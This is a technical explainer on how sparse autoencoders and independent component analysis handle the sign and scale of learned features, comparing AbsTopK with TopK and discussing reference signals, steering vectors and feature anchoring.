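The pair of opposite atoms takes up two places in the dictionary instead of one, but at most one of them is active at a time. The pair is also harder to analyze, because the two atoms appear as separate features and their labels don't show that they lie on the same line. To move a sentence from future to past, the analyst has to turn one feature off and the other on.

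Under an L1 penalty, the choice between the last two columns depends on how common each tense is. If the three tenses are equally common, the average total strength is 1.33 for the pair and 2 for the single atom, so the pair has the lower penalty. If 60% of the inputs are past, 25% present and 15% future, the averages are 1.5 and 1.1, so the single atom has the lower penalty. Dorrell proves that two atoms are always enough for data on one line, and that one is enough when more than half of the data sit at one end. Finding a single atom therefore doesn't rule out an axis with two meaningful ends.

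### Present or absent, or more and less?

Whether the pair is a defect depends on what the network represents. On one view, a feature is either absent or present to some degree, and the opposite direction has no meaning of its own. On the other, many directions are axes with a meaning at each end.

Many concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, have no obvious opposite. The best argument for one-sided features, however, is that a network can save space by representing two unrelated features as opposite directions on the same line. If the two rarely occur together, a later ReLU can separate them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studies this in a small artificial network that compresses 32 sparse, non-negative inputs into 8 dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU. Some inputs end up as opposite pairs even though all the inputs are independent. A signed component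 on such a line would combine two unrelated features into one.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that one feature can be an axis with two signs. They cite word-vector arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and contrasts such as positive and negative sentiment. Quantities that rise and fall support this view even more strongly, since they need not have an "absent" state. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a pair of opposite features in Gemma 2 2B whose combined strength closely follows the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token.

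Steering in both directions would not be enough to show whether the two signs are ends of one axis or unrelated features. In Bal's network, pushing along a shared line raises one output and lowers the other, and pushing the other way does the reverse, even though the two inputs are unrelated. A better test would be to ask judges to name each side without telling them that the two belong together, then check whether the names are opposites. Co-occurrence would also help, because unrelated features should sometimes appear in the same input, where their contributions partly cancel, while the two ends of an axis should not appear together.

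### AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues allow negative strengths. They start from sparse coding with a fixed dictionary, which minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths. A standard method is proximal gradient descent, which alternates between a step that lowers the error and a step that applies the penalty. If all strengths start at zero, the first error-lowering step gives each atom's inner product with the centred activation. Zhu and colleagues replace the atoms in this step with learned read directions, which gives the pre-activations of an SAE.

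The penalty step then adjusts each pre-activation. If strengths can't be negative, an L1 penalty gives a shifted ReLU and a fixed penalty for each active feature gives JumpReLU, by the same single-atom calculations as before. Limiting the number of non-zero strengths to k instead gives TopK. If strengths can be negative, the same limit gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs.

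For pre-activations of 3, −5, 1 and −2 with k = 2, TopK returns 3 and 1, while AbsTopK returns 3 and −5. The derivation shows that non-negativity is an extra assumption, not a consequence of sparsity, but it does not show whether that assumption suits a language model.

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. They report that AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error in most settings. The table averages their scores on six benchmark tasks over two layers of each model. Higher scores are better.

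| Task | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one body of knowledge while keeping the rest | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Avoiding gaps where a narrower feature takes over | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Removing a spurious cue from a classifier | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Disrupting one classifier without affecting others | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Changing one attribute of an entity but not others | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
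| Recognising a concept from a few features | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons and tied in one. It won all 16 in the third and fourth rows, where its lead was largest. The gaps in the other rows are small, and the scores have no error bars.

The researchers also steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B towards safer responses. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK and 79.1 for JumpReLU. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.3 to 75.9. AbsTopK scored higher than the other two SAEs on both tests at all four layers. It scored higher than a steering vector computed from labelled examples at only one layer on HarmBench, but did at least as well at all four on MMLU.

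### A conflicting comparison

In their paper on identifiable SAEs, Nelson and colleagues compared TopK with AbsTopK on artificial data, Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. Every SAE had 4,096 atoms, with 40 active on each input. Agreement in the table is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched atoms from two training runs.

| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Agreement, TopK | Agreement, AbsTopK |
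|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, unrelated atoms | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Artificial, clustered atoms | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

AbsTopK gave more stable dictionaries throughout, but on the two real networks its error was 7% and 8% higher. Its success on the artificial data is unsurprising because the researchers drew the component strengths from a symmetric distribution, which gave every component both positive and negative values.

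Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training procedure may explain why their results conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, and note that SAE performance depends heavily on how the SAE is trained. The two studies differed in many ways, including the language models they used. Nelson and colleagues scaled activations to length 1 and kept 40 features active for 768 dimensions, about 5%, while Zhu and colleagues trained with about 10%. Neither paper isolates the setting that explains the conflict.

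Any description with at most k non-negative strengths is also valid when negative strengths are allowed, so the best possible error under AbsTopK is never higher than under TopK. AbsTopK's higher error must therefore come from the encoder or training, not the dictionary. One plausible mechanism is that overlapping atoms give absent features large negative pre-activations, which TopK ignores but AbsTopK may select. If most features are one-sided, ignoring negative values is a useful filter. In the same paper, a version of AbsTopK with a more powerful, five-step encoder and a penalty on overlapping atoms had errors of 0.148 and 0.191, lower than TopK's, which fits this explanation. But TopK did not have the same encoder, so the comparison does not show that signed strengths helped.

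The studies also disagree about removing spurious cues. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored 0.381 and AbsTopK 0.330, but AbsTopK scored higher in all eight layers that Zhu and colleagues tested. Nelson and colleagues think the task may favour TopK because the task involves setting features to zero, and zero clearly means "absent" only when strengths cannot be negative. That would not explain why AbsTopK did better on the same task in Zhu and colleagues' study.

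### How common are opposite atoms?

Sun and colleagues measured opposite pairs in SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair of features by multiplying the cosine similarity of their read directions by that of their write directions, then took each feature's highest score with any other feature. Two cosines of −0.95 give a score of 0.90. Near-duplicates would also score high, but they found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

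Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and scores generally rose with how often a feature was active, for both JumpReLU and TopK. Features this active are rare. The paper's figures imply that in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, about 105 of roughly 16,000 features (0.6%) were active on more than 10% of tokens. Near-exact opposites are therefore typical of the most frequently active features, but not of the dictionary as a whole.

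These pairs come at least partly from the activations themselves. When Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the frequently active features from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no such features appeared. Dorrell's result explains that the signal appears as pairs because a non-negative dictionary splits any one-dimensional quantity that is away from its extreme value more than half the time, whether or not the two ends mean anything. Dorrell credits Sun and colleagues with showing that the pairs disappear under AbsTopK, but Sun and colleagues used JumpReLU and TopK, which both forbid negative strengths.

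Some pairs do not look like opposites. In one text, one feature of a layer 12 pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on a search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering towards either feature often moved the model's continuation towards what that feature had marked in the same text. A language model judged 71% of the continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from other texts, and 4% when the examples came from the same text. The researchers suggest that such a direction may track which topic is currently active, in which case both signs would be useful but neither would have a fixed meaning.

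Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for two-sided features directly. They built a gated SAE with a threshold on each side of zero and trained it on three sites in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Between 3.9% and 76.7% of features were active often enough on both sides to measure, depending on the site and dictionary size. The researchers warn that this percentage doesn't show whether the two sides are related in meaning, because unrelated features packed into one atom would count too.

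Their blinded audit suggests that two unrelated features often share one line, because few features had two sides that were nameable opposites, in their SAE or in the other designs they tested. In interventions, a single signed feature could push the model both ways, while a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative features could not. That makes signed features useful for control, but it doesn't show that their two sides are opposites, since two unrelated features on one line would behave the same way, as Bal's network shows.

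The saving in atoms is weak evidence for axes as well. Wieciech and colleagues found that a signed SAE with 16,384 atoms rebuilt activations about as well as an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768. If a share p of all features came in exact opposite pairs, signed strengths would reduce the number of atoms needed by a fraction p/2, so merging opposites could halve the dictionary only if every feature had an opposite. Many of the larger SAE's atoms were dead, meaning they never activated. At one setting on Pythia-1B, 62.6% were dead, leaving about 12,300 working atoms, fewer than in the signed SAE. Much of the apparent saving may therefore come from avoiding dead atoms rather than merging opposites.

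Counts of opposites also depend on whether the measure keeps the sign. Many tests treat a known direction as recovered if some atom has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal shows that an atom can pass this test even if it points in the opposite direction. If strengths must be non-negative, such an atom never activates for that feature, although an experimenter can still steer the feature by subtracting the atom.

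### The sign ambiguity returns as a labelling problem

Allowing a feature to take both signs restores the arbitrary choice of sign that non-negativity removed. In an AbsTopK SAE, an analyst can reverse the signs of a feature's atom, read direction and bias together. The pre-activation changes sign but keeps its absolute value, so the same k features stay active and the reconstruction is unchanged. One of Zhu and colleagues' features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Another training run could return the same feature with the signs reversed, and both versions would score the same on any measure of reconstruction or sparsity.

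As in ICA, a label such as "positive means man" therefore applies only to the atom it was stored with, and a two-sided feature needs a label for each side.

When a signed feature is only ever active on one side of zero, the analyst can restore the old rule by making that side positive. A feature active on both sides has no such default, and choosing its sign from its activation strengths can give a different sign on another data set.

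## Can a known reference signal fix scale and sign in principle?

Conventions such as unit variance and positive skewness set a component's scale and sign. With a reference signal, the analyst instead knows the true size or direction of something in the data before running the method. Astronomers, audio engineers and brain researchers combine ICA with reference signals. How a reference enters the data determines whether it can be used for several components.

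### Adding one known source

Suppose an analyst adds a known vector b to every activation, multiplied by a strength r that the analyst draws at random for each input:

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + rb

If r is non-Gaussian and independent of the other strengths, and the other conditions of the uniqueness theorem hold, ICA returns the added source as one of its components. The returned strength is cr, apart from a constant shift, and the returned write direction is b/c, for some non-zero number c. The analyst knows r and b, so they can find c, including its sign, by comparing either one with its returned version.

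Each of the other components has its own factor, which c does not determine, because the component can still be rescaled or flipped without changing rb. An analyst could add a hundred known sources and still not know the unit or sign of s₁. Similarly, in feature anchoring for SAEs, a known direction can set the scale and sign only of the atom anchored to it.

If ICA gives every strength a variance of 1, the analyst can even predict the size of c. Suppose r has one fixed value on a random 1% of inputs and is 0 on the rest. The returned strength should then jump by about 10.05 units whenever the source is on, as it would for any other component that is on this rarely. The analyst can learn only the direction of the jump from the run.

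The comparison can still show how well ICA separated the inserted source. If the returned strength jumps by only 9.5 instead of 10.05, the correlation between the inserted and returned strengths is 9.5/10.05, or about 0.945. Its square is 0.89, so about 11% of the returned component's variance comes from other components or from noise. The analyst can also check whether any other component's strength jumps when the source is on, which would mean that the source has leaked into that component. Neither this check nor the first one gives the unit of any other component.

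Inserting a reference signal can cause leakage because it adds a component. If the activation space already has as many components as dimensions, the extra one makes the model overcomplete, and read directions can no longer separate the components' strengths exactly.

### One non-zero measurement per component

An analyst needs one known, non-zero measurement of a component to find its factor. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the true atoms are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose a run returns (−2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) instead.

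| Point | True strengths | Returned strengths |
|---|---|---|
| P = (6, 0) | 6, 0 | −3, 0 |
| Q = (2, 2) | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |
| R = (3, 1) | 2, 1 | −1, 2 |

If the analyst knows that the first component's true strength on R is 2, and the returned strength is −1, then multiplying all of that component's returned strengths by 2/(−1) = −2 corrects them. The strength on P changes from −3 to the correct value of 6, and dividing the returned atom by −2 gives (1, 0). The second component's strengths are still twice their true values, and correcting them requires a known value for that component, such as its true strength of 1 on R. Knowing that the first component's strength on Q is 0 would not help, because multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0.

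Some measurements fix only the scale or only the sign.

| What the analyst knows about a component | Fixes its scale? | Fixes its sign? |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero strength on one input | Yes | Yes |
| A non-zero entry of its write direction | Yes | Yes |
| The length of its write direction, or the true variance of its strength | Yes | No |
| Whether a particular strength or entry is positive or negative | No | Yes |
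| That its strength on some input is 0 | No | No |

A measurement can also combine several components. Suppose the analyst knows only that the true strengths on R add up to 3. If u and v are the factors that correct the two components, then −u + 2v = 3, which has infinitely many solutions. If the analyst also knows that the total on P is 6, then −3u = 6, so u = −2 and v = 0.5. One signal can therefore calibrate every component if it records their total strength on enough different inputs. A separately inserted source cannot do this, because it contains no information about the other components' strengths.

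### A witness in maps of the sky

An inserted signal can also be informative if it becomes part of an existing component. Rodríguez-Montoya, Sánchez-Argüelles and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Component Decomposition from Millimeter Single-Channel Data*, use such a signal, which they call a witness, to calibrate maps of distant galaxies. Their camera, AzTEC, records a single wavelength band, so each survey normally gives one map, but ICA needs several. So they made more than 100 versions of the map, each with one more pattern of shared variation removed from the raw recordings than the last. The patterns removed first came mostly from the atmosphere.

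ICA then treated each pixel as an input vector with one entry per version. Each component therefore had a strength at every pixel, and these strengths formed a map. FastICA returned four such maps, which the researchers interpreted as point-like sources, extended emission, the atmosphere and an effect of the telescope's scanning pattern. They scaled each map to a standard deviation of 1 before calibrating it.

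They identified the components by summing each one's mixing coefficients, which are the entries of its write direction. In their simulation, the point sources had the largest sum and the extended emission the second largest. They chose each component's sign to make its sum positive, reasoning that its average contribution to the maps should be positive. On real data, the extended component then had a skewness of −0.67, so the skewness rule from word embeddings would have chosen the opposite sign.

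The witness set only the scale. It was an artificial point source, a two-dimensional Gaussian as wide as the telescope's beam. The researchers required it to leave the statistical properties of the data unchanged and always appear in the component they were calibrating. They placed it where the map was locally uniform, at least 3.5 beam widths from any other point source, and ran ICA again. They then fitted a Gaussian to the witness in the point-source map and divided its true brightness by the fitted brightness to get a scale factor. They repeated this at random positions, using the mean of the scale factors as the calibration and their spread as its uncertainty.

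| Data and component | Factor from witnesses | Factor from fitting components to the original maps |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, point sources | 1.44 ± 0.06 | 1.48 ± 0.42 |
| Simulated, extended emission | none | 2.78 ± 0.46 |
| Real, point sources | 1.22 ± 0.05 | 1.22 ± 0.45 |
| Real, extended emission | none | 1.57 ± 0.41 |

The simulation used about 10,000 witnesses. For point sources, the two methods agree, but the witnesses give uncertainties seven to nine times smaller.

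The factor is new information here, unlike the factor for a separately inserted source, because unit variance applies to the whole point-source map, whose true variance nobody knows in advance. The witness is a small patch of that map with a known brightness, which is equivalent to knowing a component's strength on a few inputs. At a factor of 1.44, a witness with a brightness of 6 millijanskys (a unit of radio brightness) is recovered with a strength of about 4.2. A real source with a strength of 4.2 should also have a brightness of 6 millijanskys, because it belongs to the same component.

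The results support this explanation. The simulated sky contained 30 point sources with known brightnesses between 4.5 and 8 millijanskys. After calibration, the errors in their measured brightness were roughly symmetrical around zero, with a typical size of 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the standard processing. The factor found from the witnesses therefore also worked for other sources in the same component. The extended emission needed a different factor, which was nearly twice as large in the simulation. The researchers could not think of a suitable witness for that component, so they fitted it to some of the original maps instead.

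Besides landing in the right component, a witness has to fade from one version of the map to the next as real point sources do. Suppose there are two versions, a real source has its full brightness in the first and half in the second, and the read direction averages the two. The source's strength is then 0.75 times its brightness. A witness at full brightness in both versions would have a strength equal to its brightness, so calibrating with it would make every real source appear 25% too faint. Rodríguez-Montoya and colleagues do not report how bright they made the witness in each version, but the symmetrical errors suggest that the simulation had no large bias of this kind.

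The astronomers knew, without relying on ICA, what signal a source of a given brightness produces in the telescope. Adding 5 times a returned atom to a language model's activation would not be an equivalent test, because the amount is known only in the atom's own unit, so at best the analyst gets back the same 5.

### An extra coordinate with a known value

Anderson (2017), in *Geometric Methods for Robust Data Analysis in High Dimension*, calibrates every component at once with a single extra coordinate. The aim is to find the centres of several Gaussian clusters from data points that carry no cluster labels. All the clusters have the same known covariance. The method turns this into an ICA problem:

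1. Append the number 1 to every data point.
2. Draw a random number R from a Poisson distribution, and add up R data points.
3. Add Gaussian noise so that the total amount of noise is the same for every R, leaving the last coordinate free of noise.
4. Repeat this many times and run ICA on the sums.
5. Divide each returned write direction by its last entry, then drop that entry.

Each sum contains some number of points from each cluster. These numbers are the strengths, and the cluster centres, each with a 1 appended, are the write directions. The Poisson distribution makes the strengths independent, which they would not be if every sum had the same number of points. (The algorithm also stops if R is too large, which makes the independence very slightly inexact.)

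Suppose one cluster is centred at (3, 4). Its write direction is (3, 4, 1), and ICA might return it with length 1 and the wrong sign, as (−0.588, −0.784, −0.196). Dividing by the last entry, −0.196, gives (3, 4, 1) again. Dividing by the last entry works for every cluster, because every true write direction ends in 1. This fixes scale and sign but not order, so the analyst gets an unlabelled list of centres. It works even when there are more clusters than dimensions, since it requires only the write directions, not the strengths.

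If the known entry is too small compared with the rest of the write direction, a small error in it will have a large effect. To guarantee an error of at most ε in each centre, Anderson's algorithm needs the returned directions to be accurate to within ε/57 if the centres are at most 5 units from the origin, and to within ε/5,052 if they are up to 50 units away. Appending a constant larger than 1 would reduce this problem.

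Anderson uses a similar method to find the corners of a triangle, or of its higher-dimensional equivalent, from random points inside it. Each point is a weighted average of the corners. The algorithm appends a 1 to each point and multiplies the result by a suitable random number, which makes the weights independent, each with a variance of 1. Unit variance is the true scale here, so the algorithm uses the last entry only to correct the sign.

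In both problems, the total strength of each data point is known. Each cluster point belongs to exactly one cluster, with a strength of 1, and the weights of each point in the triangle add up to 1. The appended 1 therefore records the true total, and the last coordinate still records the total after the random summing or rescaling. But an activation can contain many components, and nobody knows what their strengths should add up to. Appending a 1 to each activation would give a constant coordinate, which ICA would remove when it subtracted the mean.

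### Measuring a source at a sensor

Microphone signals have a known unit, such as volts, which the entries of an activation lack. ICA often separates a recording one frequency at a time, and the arbitrary scale at each frequency distorts the sound. Scheibler (2020), in *Generalized Minimal Distortion Principle for Blind Source Separation*, notes that without a correction the separated sources usually sound unnatural. Audio engineers usually correct the scale by reporting each source's image, the signal a microphone would record if only that source were active.

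The source's image across all the microphones is the component's contribution, s₁a₁, and its image on one microphone is one entry of that vector. *Gradient Algorithms for Complex Non-Gaussian Independent Component/Vector Extraction, Question of Convergence* sets the first entry of the write direction to 1, so that the strength equals the source's image on the first sensor. This fixes scale and sign if the source reaches that sensor. It does not determine which source the algorithm will find, so the analyst also has to supply an initial guess.

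The paper also requires the read and write directions to have an inner product of 1. If the analyst knows the whole write direction, this rule fixes the scale and sign of the read direction, and therefore of the strength. Some methods for extracting the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, start from a known write direction.

*Scale-Invariant Reconstruction of Source Images in Blind Source Separation* (Koldovský and Nesta, 2016) compares two ways to calculate an image when the write direction is unknown. One inverts the complete unmixing matrix and takes the column for the wanted source. The other uses least squares to find the vector that best reproduces the recordings when multiplied by the returned strengths. The paper proves that rescaling or flipping the returned component changes neither result.

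Inversion uses every read direction, so errors in the other components can distort the image. Least squares needs only the wanted component's read direction and the covariance of the data, but it assumes that the sources are uncorrelated. In the two-dimensional example, inversion recovers the first atom, (1, 0), exactly. Least squares on P, Q and R, without subtracting the mean, gives (1.05, 0.05), because both components are active on R and the method counts some of the second as part of the first.

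Koldovský and Nesta also derive approximate errors for a simplified case. With ten sensors and equally inaccurate read directions, the squared error is 10 units for inversion and 18 for least squares. If the error variance of the other nine read directions is four times as large, the inversion error rises to 37 but the least-squares error stays at 18. The two methods give the same result when the algorithm forces the returned strengths to be exactly uncorrelated, as the standard multi-component versions of FastICA do.

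Least squares treats everything except the wanted source as Gaussian noise. Scheibler points out that this remainder is mostly other sources, which are not Gaussian, and replaces the squared error with a measure that is less affected by a few large values. In simulated rooms with two to four microphones, this suppressed the other speakers by 1 to 2 decibels more in most cases, without increasing distortion. Sparse components in a language model would also leave a remainder with occasional large values, so least squares might have the same weakness.

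The choice of sensor is also a convention. On R, the two components contribute 2 and 1 to the first entry of the activation, but 0 and 1 to the second, so choosing the second entry instead of the first would reverse their ranking. *A RobustICA Based Algorithm for Blind Separation of Convolutive Mixtures* (2014) describes a version that scales each source by its image on the microphone with the same number, so the analyst has to settle the order of the sources before their scale.

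### Templates that select a component

A reference signal can also be a template, a rough guess at the strengths of a wanted component across the inputs. ICA then looks for a non-Gaussian component y whose similarity to the template r is above a threshold. The analyst does not add the template to the data. Mi and Xu, in *A comparative study and improvement of two ICA using reference signal methods*, describe the template as guiding a search for one component to the right stopping point. It therefore resolves the order ambiguity for that component, so the analyst does not have to extract all the others. Avoiding that extra extraction is the purpose of *A fast algorithm for one-unit ICA-R* (2007).

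*Constrained Independent Vector Analysis with Reference for Multi-Subject fMRI Analysis* (2023) explains that the search may return a different component if the threshold is too low and becomes unpredictable if it is too high. Ideally, the threshold would equal the template's similarity to the true component, but the analyst does not know this value. The paper's method therefore chooses from a set of thresholds at each step, based on how similar the current estimate is to the template.

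Suppose the template has a correlation of 0.6 with the wanted component, 0.4 with a second, independent component, and 0 with the rest. Both components pass a threshold of 0.3, and only the wanted one passes a threshold of 0.5. Neither passes a threshold of 0.7, but a mixture of the two can reach a correlation of √(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.72, so the constraint forces ICA to return a mixture. No component or mixture passes a threshold of 0.8.

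The similarity measure determines whether the template also fixes the sign. An ordinary correlation changes sign when the component is flipped, so a positive threshold excludes the flipped version. A threshold on the absolute value of the correlation would accept both versions.

The template does not fix the scale. Wein, Tomé and colleagues (2019), in *A constrained ICA-EMD Model for Group Level fMRI Analysis*, write that references can eliminate the ambiguities of ICA, but they standardise both the data and their templates to mean 0 and variance 1, so the scale is still a convention. Choosing the scale that minimises the squared difference between y and r would not help either. If the true component and the template both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, the error is smallest when the component is multiplied by 0.6, a factor that measures the quality of the template rather than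 the size of the component.

An earlier method, from Lu and Rajapakse's *Constrained Independent Component Analysis*, removes these ambiguities without a template by making ICA return its components in a specified order and with a normalised unmixing matrix. These constraints make the output reproducible, but they are conventions and provide no outside information about scale.

A template can also come from the data being analysed. Wein and colleagues split brain scans from ten people into spatial patterns, matched similar patterns across people, and averaged them to make 20 templates. Using the same templates for everyone makes components and their signs easier to compare between people. But flipping the sign of a template would have flipped the corresponding component in all ten people, so agreement between them cannot show which sign means more brain activity.

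## What happens when known vectors are put into activations or dictionaries?

A language model has no known unit like the one the astronomers got from their telescope, but a researcher can still put a known vector into its activations or into a dictionary. Where the researcher puts it determines what it can calibrate.

| Where the known vector goes | What it can calibrate | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
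| Stored activations, before fitting | How the fitting method changes the size and sign of a component like the inserted one | The units of the components already there |
| Input of a trained dictionary | How much each feature's strength changes when the vector is present | Whether the features match anything in the network |
| Weights of the dictionary | The direction and sign of the chosen atoms, and their unit if the vector has a meaningful length | All the other atoms |
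| The running network | How much a given amount of the vector changes the output | The effect of other amounts, or on other inputs |

### Steering vectors in a trained SAE

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) passed such vectors through trained SAEs to see which features they contained. Their main example came from 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Both prompts in a pair asked the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with a corrigible answer and the other did not. To get the steering vector, they subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's and averaged the differences over all the pairs. They used an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and a public SAE for layer 14.

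The features that the SAE returned had little to do with corrigibility. The steering vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's biases largely decided which features were active. Mayne and colleagues showed this by giving the SAE a vector of zeros. Four features were among the five strongest for both vectors:

| Feature | Strength on the steering vector | Strength on the zero vector | Difference |
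|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 | 5.98 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 | 0.40 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 | 0.61 |

Both strengths include the feature's bias, so the difference between them is the steering vector's contribution. That contribution is about 6% of the total for feature 4888 and negative for feature 7589.

Scaling the steering vector to the length of a normal activation did not help. Activations contain a default part that is present for every prompt, and the SAE's biases offset it. Subtracting one activation from another removes this part, and scaling the difference does not restore it. Suppose the default part has an inner product of −80 with a feature's read direction and the feature's bias is 80, so the pre-activation is usually near 0. A steering vector with an inner product of 1 gives a pre-activation of 81 when it enters the SAE alone,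 and 90 when it is made ten times as long. The original vector gives about 1 when it is added to a normal activation.

A known vector can therefore test an encoder only if the analyst adds it to real activations and compares the strengths before and after. Adding it in several sizes would show whether the encoder loses a fixed proportion or a fixed amount. Suppose the analyst adds 5, 10 and 15 units of an atom. If the strength rises by 4, 8 and 12, the encoder recovers 80% of what was added. If it rises by 4, 9 and 14, the encoder loses 1 unit each time, as it does under L1 shrinkage. In both cases, the feature's strength is still measured in units that the SAE defines.

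The other obstacle was that the SAE could not return negative strengths. A faithful description of the steering vector needs many of them, because 51.2% of the features active on either kind of prompt were stronger on the non-corrigible prompts. Feature 14004 was active mainly on the non-corrigible prompts, yet its strength on the steering vector was 0.00. Feature 3517 rarely responded to either kind of prompt, but it became active on the steering vector because its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of feature 14004. At that similarity, −5 units of one direction project onto the other as about +4.1 units. An analyst reading the output would have concluded that the steering vector adds feature 3517, when it mostly subtracts feature 14004.

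Some researchers skip the encoder and search directly for strengths that rebuild the steering vector from the SAE's atoms. Mayne and colleagues note that this avoids the problem with the biases, but the search must still allow negative strengths and choose between nearly opposite atoms. They propose running the SAE separately on the two activations of each pair, then subtracting the strengths. All the inputs are then normal activations, and the difference between two non-negative strengths can be negative. However, this method introduces two SAE errors per pair instead of one, and they left testing it to future work. An SAE with signed strengths, such as AbsTopK, would solve the sign problem but not the problem of the missing default part.

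### Anchoring atoms to known directions

Tang and colleagues put known vectors into the dictionary itself. Their feature anchoring adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ × (squared distance between the first k read directions and the anchors + squared distance between the first k atoms and the anchors)

For synthetic data, the k anchors are true directions chosen at random. For real data, each anchor is the average activation of all inputs with a given label, scaled to unit length.

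The synthetic benchmark has 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if its inner product with some learned direction had an absolute value above 0.95. They scored only the features they had not anchored, so the gains come from anchoring's indirect effects on the rest of the dictionary.

| SAE | Recovered without anchoring | Recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
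| TopK | 84.90% | 87.63% |
| BatchTopK | 84.80% | 89.38% |
| Matryoshka (trained at several dictionary sizes or sparsity levels at once) | 83.70% | 87.32% |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |

The gains are modest, and they disappear where TopK already does well. With 32 active features, TopK recovered everything with or without anchors, and with 64, anchors slightly lowered recovery, from 93.9% to 93.4%. The paper's main table lists 0% recovery for the anchored ReLU SAE, but a separate table lists 85.50% on the same number of features. The average best inner product in that row is 0.292, and it would be at least 0.81 if 85.50% of the features had scored above 0.95. The row must use a much lower threshold or contain an error.

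The gains were larger on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. Tang and colleagues anchored 30 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using each class's average embedding as a stand-in for its true direction. Recovery rose from 0% to 24.13% for TopK, and the average best inner product rose from 0.517 to 0.851. Unlike for the synthetic data, the paper does not state whether these scores exclude the anchored classes. Including them would matter little, since they can add at most 3 percentage points to recovery and about 0.015 to the average.

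Similarity between classes is a more serious concern. The researchers did not subtract the overall mean before averaging each class, so every anchor contains whatever all the images have in common. One learned direction can also count as a match for several classes. An atom anchored to one breed of dog might therefore be scored as recovering other breeds that have no atom of their own. Subtracting the mean first and allowing each atom to match only one class would show how much of the gain remains.

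Anchoring determines the sign of an anchored atom, because the penalty is far higher for the reversed vector than for the anchor. This cannot be confirmed from the scores, which use absolute values. Anchoring does not determine the atom's size. Every anchor has length 1 by construction, so a strength of 5 on an anchored atom means 5 units of length, as in any SAE with atoms of length 1.

Anchoring can distort strengths because it pulls the read direction and the atom towards the same vector. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the read direction for the atom (1, 0) must be (1, −1) to cancel the overlapping atom (1, 1). If the read direction and the atom are both anchored at (1, 0), the strength on R = (3, 1) is 3 instead of 2, and the strength on Q = (2, 2) is 2 instead of 0. The penalty is soft, so training could move the read direction part of the way back. The error would also be smaller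 in the synthetic benchmark, where no two true directions have an inner product above 0.1.

Keeping the anchor's original length would not be enough to fix the size. If an anchor d has length 5 and the read direction is also d, an activation equal to d gets a strength of 25. The read direction would have to be d/25 for the strength to be 1. Using d itself as the read direction gives a strength of 1 only when d has length 1.

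### Units from labels

Labelled data can supply the missing length. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) builds dictionaries from labels for one task in GPT-2 Small. The task is to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Each sentence has three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. For each value of an attribute, the dictionary vector is the average activation over the sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences. The overall average plus the vectors for a sentence's three attribute values then approximates the activation for that sentence.

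These vectors always have a coefficient of 1, so the size of each component is the length of its vector. Makelov and colleagues justify this by noting that a name is either in the sentence or not. To change "Mary" to another name inside the model, they subtract the vector for "Mary" and add the vector for the other name. They compared this with a stricter edit, which replaces the activation with one from a sentence that contains the other name. The model predicted the same next word after both edits in more than 80% of cases. This is good evidence that the vectors are roughly the right length, though a vector that was 10% too short might often lead to the same word.

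The length of a single vector still depends on the data set. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 10 whenever it is present. If it is present in 30% of the sentences, the vector for "present" has length 7, and the vector for "absent" has length 3 and points in the opposite direction. If it is present in half of them, both vectors have length 5. The step from "absent" to "present" has length 10 in both cases, so it is the better unit.

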